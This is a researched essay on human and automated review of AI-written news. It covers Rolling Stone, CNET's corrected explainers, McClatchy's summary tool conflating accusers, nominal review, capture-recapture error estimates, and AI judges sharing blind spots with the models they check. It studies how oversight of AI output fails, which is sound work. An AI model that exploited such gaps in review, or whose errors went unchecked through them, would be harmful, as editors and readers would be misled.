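According to Jackie, three friends met her that night, and two of them worried about what reporting a rape would do to their social lives. The story also quoted the third, under the name "Randall", angrily refusing to talk to the magazine. Nobody at *Rolling Stone* had spoken to him. The checker saw this and wrote on the draft, "Put this on Jackie? Any way we can confirm with him?" She raised it with Erdely and the story's editor, Sean Woods, and they decided they were comfortable leaving it as it was.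 "Randall" was a student called Ryan Duffin, who later told the investigators the conversation had never happened. Erdely said that if she had known this, she would have switched to another case immediately.

The checker missed other gaps. She relied on Erdely's exchanges with the fraternity instead of presenting the detailed allegations to it herself. The fraternity could have told her that it had no record of a party that night and that none of its members worked as a lifeguard at the pool. She also wrongly believed that the university had accepted the story as true. Her four hours on the phone with Jackie could only establish that the draft matched Jackie's account, since Jackie was the source of both. The call still made the checker more confident, because Jackie kept correcting small details.

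Woods made most of the decisions that let the story through. He approved the false names for the friends, allowed the "Randall" quotation to run, and cut a line that told readers Jackie would not give the lifeguard's full name. He and the managing editor, Will Dana, agreed to stop looking for the lifeguard. Dana later said he had not known that the man's existence was unconfirmed, and that he had trusted the fact-checking to straighten everything out. But the head of checking, Coco McPherson, was deferring to the editors. She had read the final draft and raised nothing because she had faith in everyone involved, and she described the decision not to contact the friends as one for editors "above my pay grade".

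*Rolling Stone* asked Columbia not to name the checker because she had no authority to make decisions. The request was considerate, but her lack of authority was also the problem. She had found a lead that would probably have discredited the story if followed, but she could only write a question in the margin.

The investigators concluded that checkers must have the power to challenge senior writers and editors. That power is not quite enough, because this checker did challenge and lost. She could also have taken the matter to McPherson and didn't, which is understandable for someone with a year and a half on the staff. It would have helped if an unanswered query about a central claim held the story by default until someone resolved it. An editor could still overrule the checker, but would have to give the reason in a signed note that someone more senior would see. Dana told the investigators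 that he would have acted on any discrepancy he had heard about, and under this rule he would have heard about Randall.

If a junior employee could stop a story only over claims it can't do without, trifles wouldn't hold up important stories. Sources couldn't stall publication by not returning calls, because the editor could still publish as long as the text made clear who was not reached. Stopping a story also does less damage than it seems to on deadline. Erdely had found other rape cases at the university with formal findings, and could have built the article on one of those.

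*Rolling Stone*'s senior editors did not think their system needed changing. McPherson was sure the policies had not failed and blamed people's decisions to work around them because of the subject. But a policy is weak if it lets editors set aside a checker's doubts about the central source without telling anyone.

### Easy claims and important claims in AI text

The claims that are easy to check are often not the ones a story depends on. In "Jaegers Grenze" a checker could confirm the caravan in a minute, but the story depended on whether Relotius had met the militia. Jackie could describe the clock reading 12:52 as she entered the room, but the magazine never established that the man she came with existed.

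Reviewers of AI-generated text face a worse version of the same mismatch. The obscure facts that a model tends to get wrong usually take a document or a phone call to check, while the well-known facts it tends to get right take seconds. A reviewer who starts with the quickest checks will therefore spend time on claims that were probably right anyway.

The confirmed details then make the rest look better than it should. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a draft's central claim is true, and checks ten background details. Say that all ten would turn out correct 90% of the time when the central claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, since the model takes its background from widely published facts in both cases. If all ten are correct, the chance that the central claim is true becomes:

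(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72 / 0.88 ≈ 82%

Ten successful checks have moved it by two percentage points. If at least one detail is wrong, the same calculation gives 0.08 / 0.12, or about 67%. So a wrong detail is a useful warning, but correct details are only weak evidence that the story is true. The figures are made up, but the result holds whenever a false story would have nearly as many correct details as a true one. Relotius's false stories often did, and so did the *Berlingske* article about polluted water.

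A count of checked claims hides whether the most important ones were checked. "We verified 18 of the 20 claims" could be true of a draft in which the two unverified claims were that the event happened and that the witness exists. It is more useful to list the claims the whole text depends on and report on each separately.

The lower standard for scenes also makes no sense for a model's draft. *Der Spiegel* checked descriptions of places less strictly because a reporter had been there to see them. If a model writes that the coach stood by the empty pool with her arms folded, and nothing in the reporter's notes describes it, nobody saw it. The reviewer should cut it, however plausible it is.

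In other respects, a department built to catch error is better suited to checking AI text than it was to catching Relotius's fabrications. Hallucinations are common enough to justify the expense, and a model does not normally tailor its errors to a particular checker's habits or win his trust in person. Routine look-ups are also the easiest part of the work to automate, and the Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes an experimental tool for them.

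A reviewer with 20 minutes to check a machine-written version of the pool story should start with the sentence about the councillor's brother. It accuses a named person of something close to corruption and turns the story into one about a scandal. The property record will show whether the brother owns the land, and if he doesn't, there is no scandal to report. The reviewer should then call the coach, using a number from the swimming club, and check the repair bill in the engineer's estimate. The year the pool opened can wait until last because the paper can fix a mistake there with a correction.

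## Where approval by one reviewer fails

The reviewer of the pool story had 20 minutes. At Quartz, where one AI-assisted reporter produces most of the website's stories, no single reviewer could spend even half that long on each. Waugh counted at least 52 articles by that reporter on 8 October 2026 and put the likely output at about 20,000 words a day. If one person reviewed 50 such stories in an eight-hour day, each would get 9.6 minutes. A story with 20 claims would get just under 29 seconds per claim, even if the reviewer spent all that time checking claims.

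The same person could still read all 50 stories, because their 20,000 words take about 83 minutes at 240 words a minute. A reviewer could therefore truthfully report having read them all after checking almost none of the claims.

Suppose checking a claim takes two minutes. A story with 20 claims then takes 40 minutes, and 50 such stories take more than 33 hours. In eight hours, the reviewer can either check 12 stories fully and let the other 38 go out unchecked, or give all 50 about a quarter of the checking they need.

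Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, writes this limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Some of the evidence that time matters comes from research Naito cites on patent examiners. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

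Cutting *L* helps as much as cutting *V*. Quartz's stories are mostly rewrites of other outlets' work, so the reporter could link each claim to the passage it came from. If comparing each claim with its passage took 20 seconds, 50 stories would take about five and a half hours. One person could do that, but it would show only that the rewrite matched its source article.

Short texts can make a reviewer's load look smaller than it is. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes an experiment in which the *Daily Beast*, a political tabloid, used AI to write "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the guardrails the *Beast* had set. A person can read 150 words in about 40 seconds, but checking them means reading the original as well. If the original has 1,000 words, the reading alone takes nearly five minutes.

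### A fact box with nothing behind it

In May 2025 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* published a feature about an author, with a fact box that was wrong about his prizes and books. The paper has an AI tool that builds fact boxes from its own archive. Its editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said that someone had searched in an open AI tool instead, and that nobody had checked the result. The published correction, which Tobitt reproduces, gives a slightly different account, connecting the errors with tests of the archive-based tools. It adds that *Politiken*'s procedures always require human control and approval.

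An approving editor needs to know which tool produced a box, because a box built from the archive and one written by a chatbot look the same on the page. The archive box can come with the articles it draws on, so the editor can check it against them. The chatbot's answer may come as a list of statements without sources, and the editor then has to redo the research or take the list on trust. Looking up a few prizes and book titles would not have taken long, but on a busy evening even that is easy to put off when the box looks complete.

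*Politiken* and *Wired* both had the right rule, but at both publications a story could go live with a required step missing. At *Wired*, first-time contributors such as Margaux Blanchard should generally get both a fact-check and a senior edit. A publishing system can prevent missed steps by blocking a story until a second person approves it, but it can't make that person read the story.

### Text that looks finished

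In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using its own AI engine to draft short explainers on personal finance, and published 77. Although the model is long out of date, the case is still useful because CNET rechecked every story and announced the result, which few publishers have done.

CNET's editors outlined the stories, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that an editor with expertise in the topic had reviewed and fact-checked each story. After critics found errors in one story, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, as Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports.

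That is 53%, a figure that includes corrections of every kind, not only those of false claims. Guglielmo described only a small number of the corrections as substantial. Others fixed incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording, and some replaced phrases that closely followed other publishers' text. She said that in a handful of stories the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copied sentences, according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*.

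One of the worst errors could be found without any research. The AI Incident Database reproduces a report by the news site Futurism that quotes CNET's explainer on compound interest. CNET told readers that if they put $10,000 into an account paying 3%, compounded annually, they would "earn" $10,300. That figure is the total balance after one year, including the deposit. The interest earned is $300, so CNET's figure was about 34 times too high.

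That example contains the 10,300 that an editor who knows finance expects to see, and only the verb is wrong. Expertise may even have made the slip easier to miss, because the editor already knew what the sentence was supposed to mean. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, which fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that wrong answers got more approval when the arguments for them were smoother.

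The team that approved CNET's explainers also audited them, so it must have been able to find most of the problems. It probably had more time for the audit, and the public criticism gave it a strong reason to be careful. It was also looking for errors, whereas before publication it had been turning drafts into publishable stories. A reviewer can look for errors from the start by recalculating every number and asking what would make each sentence false.

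### Mistakes the reviewer would never have made

McClatchy, a chain of 29 American daily newspapers, has a program called the Content Scaling Agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. It turns a reporter's published story into new versions, such as a bulleted summary, a video script or an explainer written to do well on Google. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an editor pastes in a link, chooses up to five target audiences and sets a length of 200 to 1,500 words. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

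In April 2026 the chain's *Sacramento Bee* used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence conflated the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who worked on the original story reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake. The paper later removed the line without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy.

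Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, replied that the paper's journalists had reviewed the article before publication and "confirmed it was factual". He said an editor made the change shortly afterwards because the editor thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a particular statement. Whether the sentence was false, as CJR describes it, or ambiguous, as Farmer does, the people who knew the material best had approved a sentence about an alleged assault that an editor then had to remove.

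A reporter who has interviewed several women about assaults is unlikely to confuse them in her own copy. When she rereads her own draft, she looks for the mistakes she tends to make, such as a misspelled name or a missing word. In the AI version, the details all came from reporting she recognised, but the program had joined them incorrectly. CJR points out that such tools give journalists the extra task of comparing a machine's copy with their reporting and catching errors they would never have introduced.

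Reviewers of AI output can also miss errors they have no reason to look for. In January 2026 *The New York Times* ran a book review by a freelancer, Alex Preston, containing language from a *Guardian* review of the same book. Preston said that an AI tool had added it to his draft and that he had failed to spot it. Few writers check their own drafts for other people's sentences. Smaalenenes Avis, a Norwegian local paper, used AI to remove a red tint from a photograph of two politicians. The tool also altered their faces, which someone checking a colour correction could easily overlook.

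The reporters may also have been checking the text against memory, which an AI summary can distort. *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno with 25-second animations of a car hitting a pedestrian. Two AI systems produced 20 summaries, 19 of which omitted the collision. When people read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of what they had watched shifted towards the summary. Watching a short animation is very different from months of reporting, but the result is a reason to check an AI version against the notes.

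For the Swalwell article, that would have meant checking each sentence about an accuser by writing down which woman it concerned and finding the statement in her interview. This work is slow and uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Reviewers who cannot stop a story

McClatchy emphasises on the tool's information page that humans must review its output before publication. However, many of the chain's reporters could review a text but had no power to refuse it.

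At a staff meeting on 17 March 2026, Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, discussed reporters who did not want their names on AI versions of their work. She said that if a reporter's contract let them withhold their byline, the company would run the AI version anyway, and an editor could put their own name on it. If the contract gave no such right, the reporter's name would stay. Her colleague Eric Nelson told the meeting that the company needed "more stories" and "more inventory", TheWrap reports.

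In CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Bee* and vice chair of its union, explains that reporters there withhold their names so the public won't think they sign off on the AI versions, "because we do not". Two weeks later, management treated reporters' review as approval anyway, with Farmer citing their review of the Swalwell article as confirmation that it was factual.

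A reporter who expects the text to run whatever she decides has less reason to read it closely, and her silence doesn't mean she agrees with it. Refusing can also put a reporter at a disadvantage. Bryan Clark of the *Idaho Statesman*, another McClatchy paper, told CJR that reporters feared falling behind in page views, which newsroom leaders track, if they kept their names off AI stories.

*The New York Times* prohibits using generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review. But in April its managers struck down or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including one that would have made human oversight a contractual duty. They argue that they need flexibility because the technology is changing. That is a fair point about contracts that run for several years, but the same flexibility lets them relax the review requirement when it becomes inconvenient.

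McClatchy has lost many of the people who could do the reviewing. It laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. A story there can't go to a second editor in the building. In November, the chief operating officer described a plan to have AI agents take over repeated tasks throughout the company, including core ones. Executives defend the plan as a matter of survival. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that they told staff visitors to McClatchy's publications had fallen by 39% in a year. In Naito's terms, the company is raising *V* while cutting *C*.

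### An experiment on checking AI answers

The newsroom cases come from publications that got caught, so they can't show how often one reviewer succeeds, but an experiment can. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a site for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, "according to the AI", for a given year and type of emission, and the participant marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control which were wrong. Every screen showed the rules for a correct figure.

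The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and the others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a 75-pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The scores cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

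People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures overall. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher as a result, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Neither score is impressive, since a person who rejected all seven figures without looking would have scored 57%.

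The bonus made no meaningful difference, and neither did the first three figures. The second result is surprising, because an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues found that people rely more on a system when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may be too few to build much trust.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or row. They caught only 31% of the wrong figures that required an understanding of the rules to spot. In one table, recognising a correct figure required familiarity with two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and just 21% of participants accepted it.

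Single reviewers did fairly well on the simpler errors, catching about four in five. They were ordinary people with no training beyond a short tutorial, and they spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. They had a single claim to check and the source record on the same screen. An editor looking at the pool's $2.3 million repair bill beside the engineer's estimate would be in a similar position.

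Suppose 20 false claims reach a reviewer in a day. At the rate for simple slips, the reviewer would miss about four. If all 20 took some understanding to spot, the reviewer would miss about 14. CNET's interest error was probably closer to the second kind, because the number itself was right.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The sceptics among them were more accurate, mostly because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. Editors might consider this when assigning reviewers. Trying to make everyone suspicious is less promising. Naito cites experiments in which labelling a text as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate whether it was true or false.

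The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Prose is also harder to check than a table, because the reviewer has to pick out the claims before finding the record for each. Nobody in the study was working to an editor's deadline.

The finding about corrections probably matters more in a newsroom than it did in the study. Participants who rejected a figure had to type a number, but an editor who rejects a draft just before deadline may have to rewrite it or fill the space with something else, which is a strong reason to approve it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct it. A newsroom could let the reviewer mark the doubtful sentence and return the draft for someone else to fix.

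### Approval without examination

When these conditions last, reviewers can keep approving texts without examining their content, which is called *nominal review*. Naito argues that it sets in when the volume of work stays above capacity, people remain accountable for errors, reviewers' capacity grows slowly, and outsiders can submit as much as they like. Under those conditions, if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

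Naito has in mind patent offices and courts, which can't easily control how many applications or filings they receive. A publisher, however, decides how many AI drafts to make, so if Quartz can't review 50 stories a day, the simplest remedy is to publish fewer.

Some published mistakes strongly suggest that nobody read the final text, because anyone who had would have removed them. In May 2026 *The Telegraph* ran a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping with a paragraph in the middle offering "two additional subheads". Two months later Bristol Live posted a story on Facebook that ended with an offer to write alternative headlines. An article on the website Space Daily opened with a chatbot's statement that it now had all its sources and would write the article.

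A byline also doesn't prove that the named reporter reviewed the story. Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, found her byline on a story that its website, Cleveland.com, had published during her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The site said it had added her name by mistake, and it changed the byline to a desk that uses AI tools. According to the desk's own description, staff review and edit its work.

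Nominal review is usually hard to spot because it can look like an improvement in the AI. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error and the reviewers catch 80. If the reviewers get tired and catch only 20, the number of published errors rises from 20 to 80. But a manager who counts the errors caught will see that number fall from 80 to 20 and may conclude that the AI has got better.

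An editor can test a reviewer directly by inserting known false claims into some drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches. Five planted errors can be enough to reveal a serious problem, since a reviewer who normally catches half of such errors would miss all five only about 3% of the time. With more planted errors, the editor can also estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 75%. If she also finds 30 real errors in the same drafts, they probably contained about 30/0.75 = 40, so about ten remain.

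That estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Almost any reviewer would look good if the planted error were a misspelled name. A better test would move a quotation from one speaker to another, as in the Swalwell article, or cut a caveat from the middle of a sentence. A planted error could also get published, so the system should be unable to release test drafts. Beck and colleagues mention planted items only as an idea for future studies, and their experiment doesn't show how well the method works. Reviewers who know about the tests may also pay more attention.

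Rejection rates take less effort to collect. If one draft in ten had a problem that a careful reader would catch, the chance of 50 drafts in a row without any would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A reviewer who has approved 50 in a row has therefore either had very good drafts or stopped checking carefully, and rechecking a few of them will show which. The rate should count only drafts sent back for changes to claims, since a reviewer can send back many drafts over punctuation without checking the claims.

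The time a reviewer spends on an item can show that they didn't review it. Quartz's stories average about 385 words, which take roughly a minute and a half to read, so a reviewer who approves one after 20 seconds hasn't read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that they did review it, because a person can leave a draft on the screen while doing something else. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants also spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged the figure correctly or not. A log of whether the reviewer opened the source is better evidence.

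### When one reviewer is enough

One reviewer is enough when an error would do little harm, the claims are easy to check, and the publication can undo the consequences. The reviewer still needs time to check the claims, access to the record, and the power to refuse approval.

One reviewer's approval is nearly enough for one of McClatchy's AI versions. In April 2026 the *Miami Herald* ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about the possible disappearance of customer weighing scales from Publix supermarkets, followed by a 212-word summary made with the tool. One person could compare the two texts in a few minutes. If the summary got a detail wrong, the paper could fix it, and hardly anyone would be worse off. The Swalwell article meets none of these conditions. It contained grave allegations about a named man, the evidence was in interviews with anonymous women, and a correction can't reach everyone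 who read the first version.

These conditions do not always occur together. CNET's interest example was easy to check and correct, but a reader might have made a decision about savings before the correction. Someone should have redone the sum before publication, and one careful person could have done it.

Requiring two reviewers for every story would take a lot of staff time. Suppose that 2% of a paper's routine stories contain a false claim and that the first reviewer catches three quarters of them. One story in 200 then goes out with an error. A perfect second reviewer who spent ten minutes on each story would need more than 33 hours to prevent that one error. That is far too long to spend preventing a wrong opening time, but it may be justified to prevent a false accusation.

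The stakes can vary within a single story. If the pool story ends with the opening hours of the city's other pools, one editor can check them against the council's website and approve them. But the sentence about the councillor's brother needs a second reviewer, even when the desk is short of time.

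## What a second checker adds, human or machine

A second reviewer's effect on the sentence about the councillor's brother depends on what they check. Suppose the property record correctly names the landowner, who only shares a name with the brother. Two editors who each compare the sentence with the record will both approve it. A second editor who phones the councillor and asks whether the landowner is his brother could catch the mistake.

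A simple formula captures the difference. Suppose a share *s* of all errors is a *shared blind spot*, meaning that every checker misses those errors for the same reason, and each checker catches a share *d* of the rest. If the checkers' other misses are unrelated, the share of errors that gets past *n* checkers is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

Errors in the blind spot always get through, and each checker lets through a share 1 − *d* of the other errors that reach them. With *d* at 0.7, the formula gives these miss rates:

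| Number of checkers | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22.2% |

In the right-hand column, a third checker catches only five more errors in every hundred, and no number of checkers can get the miss rate below 20%. Shrinking the blind spot to 10% helps more, because two checkers then miss 18.1% of errors, which is lower than any number of checkers could reach with a 20% blind spot. An *independent check*, which uses different evidence or methods from the earlier ones, shrinks the blind spot. The 70% and 20% are made up, and a newsroom would have to measure its own figures.

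### Five rounds of editing on one book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, came out in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that he later found 26 quotations that didn't hold up. The count and the description of the editing are his own, and he has a reason to present the editing as thorough.

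The main point doesn't depend on Rosenbaum's word, because The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reports more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections the Times reviewed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she "never said that". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations attributed to her book did not appear in it and were also wrong. Meredith Broussard had spoken the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. Half of a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre was accurate, and he thought the other half fitted his work, though he had not said it verbatim.

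Five independent checks would have left very few bad quotations. If each check had caught 70% of them, about one in 400 would have survived all five, so the manuscript would have had to start with more than 10,000 for 26 to remain. Even at a 30% catch rate, it would have had to start with about 155, in a book with a little over 400 citations. It is much more likely that the editors read the manuscript but seldom compared its quotations with the originals.

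Rosenbaum's description fits this. He writes that editors and proofreaders challenged citations. Obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, were easy to catch, he says, but some errors that read cleanly survived. He also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during the editing. If so, some errors may have entered after the early rounds, and only the later editors could have caught them.

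For the new edition, Rosenbaum confirmed Swisher's quotation with her by text message. Texting her before publication would have been more useful than another round of editing.

### Estimating what both readers missed

In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya published a way to estimate how many errors remain in a text after two people have checked it, using the overlap between their lists of errors. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* explains the reasoning.

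Suppose the first reader finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reader found 18 of the first reader's 30, or 60%. If she caught 60% of all errors, the text contains 24/0.6 = 40 errors. Between them they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain. In general, if the readers find *A* and *B* errors with *C* in common, the estimated total is *A* × *B*/*C*. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch on one day and counting how many marked ones they catch on another.

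The method assumes that the first reader's finds are a fair sample of all the errors, which isn't true if both readers tend to miss the same kinds of error. Suppose the text contains 50 errors, ten of which neither reader could notice. Of the other 40, the first reader could find 30 and the second 24, with 18 in common, and the estimated total would still be 40. Having found 36 errors between them, the readers would believe that four remained when there were 14.

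Some errors are also harder to notice than others, which has a similar effect. If a text has 20 easy errors that each reader has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 hard ones with a 30% chance, each reader finds 24 errors on average. Both readers find 18 of the same errors, so the estimated total is 32. Together they have found 30 different errors and expect two more, but ten remain.

The same problem affects any plan that assumes a single catch rate. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) calculated how many errors remain when the chance of noticing them varies. In one example, readers catch 75% of errors on average, and two readings leave about 1.4 times as many errors as a fixed 75% would predict. In another, they catch 90% on average, and four readings leave 22 times as many as a fixed 90% would predict, though that is still only about 22 of every 10,000 errors.

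In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested several versions of the method on software documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. The researchers knew how many defects each document contained. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could fall well short of the true number. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also conclude that unmet assumptions lead to underestimates. A newsroom with two readers should therefore treat its estimate as a minimum.

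The estimate can also be too high if one reader concentrates on names and the other on figures, because they will find few of the same errors. With no overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. An editor who wants the estimate should therefore have both people check the whole text for the same things, without conferring. But the best way to catch errors is to have them check in different ways, so a newsroom might do this only for an occasional sample of stories.

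### Easing off when someone else is checking

The miss-rate formula assumes that people check as carefully when others are also checking as they do alone. The editors of "Jimmy's World" didn't, since Milton Coleman half-consciously expected those above him to catch whatever he missed. Psychologists call this kind of reduced effort in a group *social loafing*.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also check less carefully when the other checker is a robot. Participants looked for defects on circuit boards, some alone and others after a robot had inspected and marked the boards. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3. The average number missed roughly doubled, from 0.8 to 1.7.

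Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. The researchers suspect that the people paired with the robot looked in the right places but paid less attention. Those people would have honestly told an editor that they had checked properly.

The size of the effect could be quite different for an editor reading prose than for someone checking circuit boards. But even a moderate drop in each person's effort can cancel the benefit of a second checker. If one person working alone catches 70% of errors, two people who each still catch 70% will together catch 91%, leaving aside any blind spot they share. If both drop to 60%, they catch 84% together. If both drop to about 45%, they catch 70% together, the same as one careful person working alone, and the newsroom pays for twice the work.

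Giving the two people different questions should help, because neither can fill in their part by assuming that the other has done it. One editor might have to note which page of the engineer's estimate contains the repair bill, and the other what the coach said on the phone.

### When extra checks cause accidents

Some organisational theorists argue that extra checks can do harm as well as waste effort. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out *normal accident theory* in a 1984 book on nuclear power plants and other dangerous technologies. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time to step in. Perrow called the accidents "normal"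 because they result from how the system is built, even if no single part is unusually bad.

Nieman Reports' *The Siegal Committee Report*, a 2003 essay, uses the theory to criticise the reforms that *The New York Times* proposed after the Jayson Blair scandal. Its author counts well over 100 recommendations from the paper's committees and argues that adopting even a quarter of them would make the paper more complex and give problems new ways to spread. The essay compares this to a family whose car has faulty brakes, steering and accelerator, and who replace nearly every part of the car with an untested one. It also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote that, according to the theory, redundancy is likely to make a system more opaque and hidden interactions more likely.

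In 1998 CNN and *Time* jointly ran a story alleging that American forces had used nerve gas in Laos, which an essay in Nieman Reports lists among journalism's embarrassing failures. According to the essay, *Time* suspended its own fact-checkers' work after a summary from CNN convinced its editors that the project had enough research behind it. CNN never consulted its own military experts. Having two organisations' names on the story made it look more thoroughly checked, but the partnership had removed a check that *Time* would otherwise have made.

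The case for redundancy comes from *high reliability theory*, which holds that training, backup checks and a strong shared culture can make accidents very rare even in dangerous work. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and the handling of nuclear weapons. The longer essay doubts that newsrooms can copy this, because it requires strict discipline and constant practice, such as weekly plagiarism drills for all staff. But planting known errors in a few drafts is a similar drill, and it takes one editor a few minutes.

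The objection is also stronger against a hundred simultaneous reforms than against one more check on one sentence. Phoning the councillor doesn't affect the rest of the paper in ways that are hard to see. Most newsrooms are also less tightly coupled than a power plant, because an editor can usually hold a story until the next day. A website publishing 50 stories a day has lost much of that flexibility. The 2003 essays predict side effects but don't count them, so they can't show that extra checks cause more errors than they prevent.

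The theory is most useful as a warning about adding checks. When *Time*'s editors accepted CNN's summary, they relied on CNN's check instead of adding an independent one. An editor adding a new check should ask which existing check people will now be tempted to skip.

### A machine as the second checker

A newsroom that can't spare a second person may use software instead. Automated claim checkers usually extract the claims from a text, look for evidence on each one, and give a verdict. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the AI judges that Forum AI used to score chatbots' answers about the news.

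An AI model first lists every statement in an answer that might be verifiable. A filter then keeps only the claims that make sense on their own, are specific enough to check, contain a single assertion and preserve the original meaning. In the pool story, the sentence about the council's decision would become separate claims about the vote, the day, the year and the cost. Splitting the sentence this way could easily lose the implied claim that cost was the reason for the closure.

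The judge then considers each claim together with the question, the chatbot's full answer and the date of that answer. The date prevents the judge from marking a claim false because of something that happened later. The judge can search the web for evidence before it marks the claim true or false.

The rule for that verdict suits a test of chatbots better than a newsroom. Human raters, whose decisions the judge had to reproduce, marked a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise. By this rule, an invented quotation from the swimming coach would count as true, because nothing on the web contradicts it. A newsroom tool needs a third verdict for claims with no evidence either way, and the editor should treat that verdict as a reason to hold the claim.

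Even experts find these decisions difficult. The fact-checkers' agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed on the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the rule. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly complain about the UN Security Council's legitimacy, and the fact-checkers could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supported "most".

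Wilde and colleagues' averages imply that the AI judge caught about three quarters of the claims that experts had marked false, and wrongly rejected about a quarter of those they had marked true. The test claims must have been harder than usual, because the judge rejected only 1–4% of all claims in the chatbots' ordinary answers. Many of its false alarms were defensible. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and in 60% of these cases the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one answer had stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

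A rejection rate of 4% means about one flagged claim in a draft with 20 claims. An editor could easily look up that claim, even on a busy desk, but would be wrong to assume that the other 19 were true because they weren't flagged.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The judge that checked claims for NewsBench ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. ChatGPT, which also ran on GPT-5.5, had the best accuracy. The judge rejected 0.85% of its claims, compared with 3.07% for the next best chatbot. ChatGPT may simply have been more accurate, but a model is bad at catching mistakes it would make itself. This could also help explain why Suzgun and colleagues, who marked answers against BBC articles, ranked the chatbots so differently.

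In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and ten options for most questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

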